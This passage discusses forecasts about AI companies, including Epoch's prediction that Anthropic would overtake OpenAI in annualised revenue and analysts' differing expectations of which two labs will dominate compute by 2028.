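Forecasts about particular companies are easier to check. In February 2026 Epoch wrote that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in annualised revenue by the middle of the year (the forecast is listed on its *Data Insights* page), and it did. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year by the end of July, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in late August. In November 2025 Axios suggested, without giving a deadline, that large companies might buy struggling start-ups. A year later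 nobody had bought Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines.

Two bolder forecasts are still unresolved. In August 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted in an interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that the two labs would outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. At the growth rates in Epoch's illustration, a 20% share at the end of 2025 would become 47% by the end of 2028, so only slightly faster growth would make Patel right. On 4 December Pejic also predicted a two-company race, but between Anthropic and Google.

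Both men expect two leaders but disagree about whether OpenAI will be one of them, so it may be easier to predict how many labs will lead than which ones. Three years earlier, OpenAI was so far ahead that Vipra and Korinek worried about a monopoly.
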